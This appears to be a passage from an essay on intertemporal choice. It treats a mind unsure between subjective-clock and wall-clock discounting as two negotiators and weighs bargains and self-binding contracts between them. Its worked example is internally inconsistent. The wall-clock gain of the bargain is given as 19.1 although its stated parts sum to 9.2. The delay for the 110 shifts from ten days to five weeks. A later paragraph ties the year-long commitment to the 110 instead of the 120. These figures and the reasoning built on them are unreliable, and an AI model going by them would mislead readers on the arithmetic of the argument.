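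Another response treats the two views as if they were two people sharing control. They can often make a good bargain because they care about different dates. Suppose the mind must choose between 100 now and 110 in ten days, and also between 100 in one year and 120 in 1.1 years. On the subjective clock, taking the earlier reward in the first choice is worth 51.6 more than waiting, while the second choice hardly matters. On the wall clock, waiting is worth 9.9 more in the first choice and 19.1 more in the second. The two views could therefore agree to take the earlier reward in the first choice and wait in the second.

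The bargain is to take the 100 now and wait for the 120 next year. Compared with tossing a coin for each choice, this raises the mind's expected gain from 25.8 to 51.6 by the subjective clock and from 14.5 to 19.1 by the wall clock. The two clocks don't need a common scale, because the mind only compares gains measured by the same clock.

A year later, the first half of the bargain is complete, and by the subjective clock the 120 is now worth only 6, compared with 100 for the earlier reward. If the mind bargains afresh, a negotiator for the subjective clock would have good reason to abandon the agreement. The bargain survives only if the mind treats itself as bound by it, which is again a way of preserving its original priorities.

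The mind could therefore bind itself today. By its present average, getting the 110 instead of the 100 is worth up to 4.7 units, so it should be willing to pay that much for a contract that removes the choice. If it expects to settle its doubt before the year is up, it has no reason to pay. It would wait for the 110 anyway if its values turned out to follow the wall clock. If they turned out to follow the subjective clock, today's average gives almost no weight to what it would do in a year's time.

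A mind that cannot bind itself can plan around the choice it expects to make. He and Zhou survey these strategies for people with changing preferences and say that no single standard can rank them. The plan that looks best today may look poor next year, and there is no obvious reason to judge it by the preferences held at one date rather than the other. For a mind with two clocks, binding is easiest to defend when it covers a particular choice for a limited time. A promise to wait five weeks for the 110 protects one plan, whereas permanently fixing today's weights would make the mind act as if it had settled a question it still considers open.
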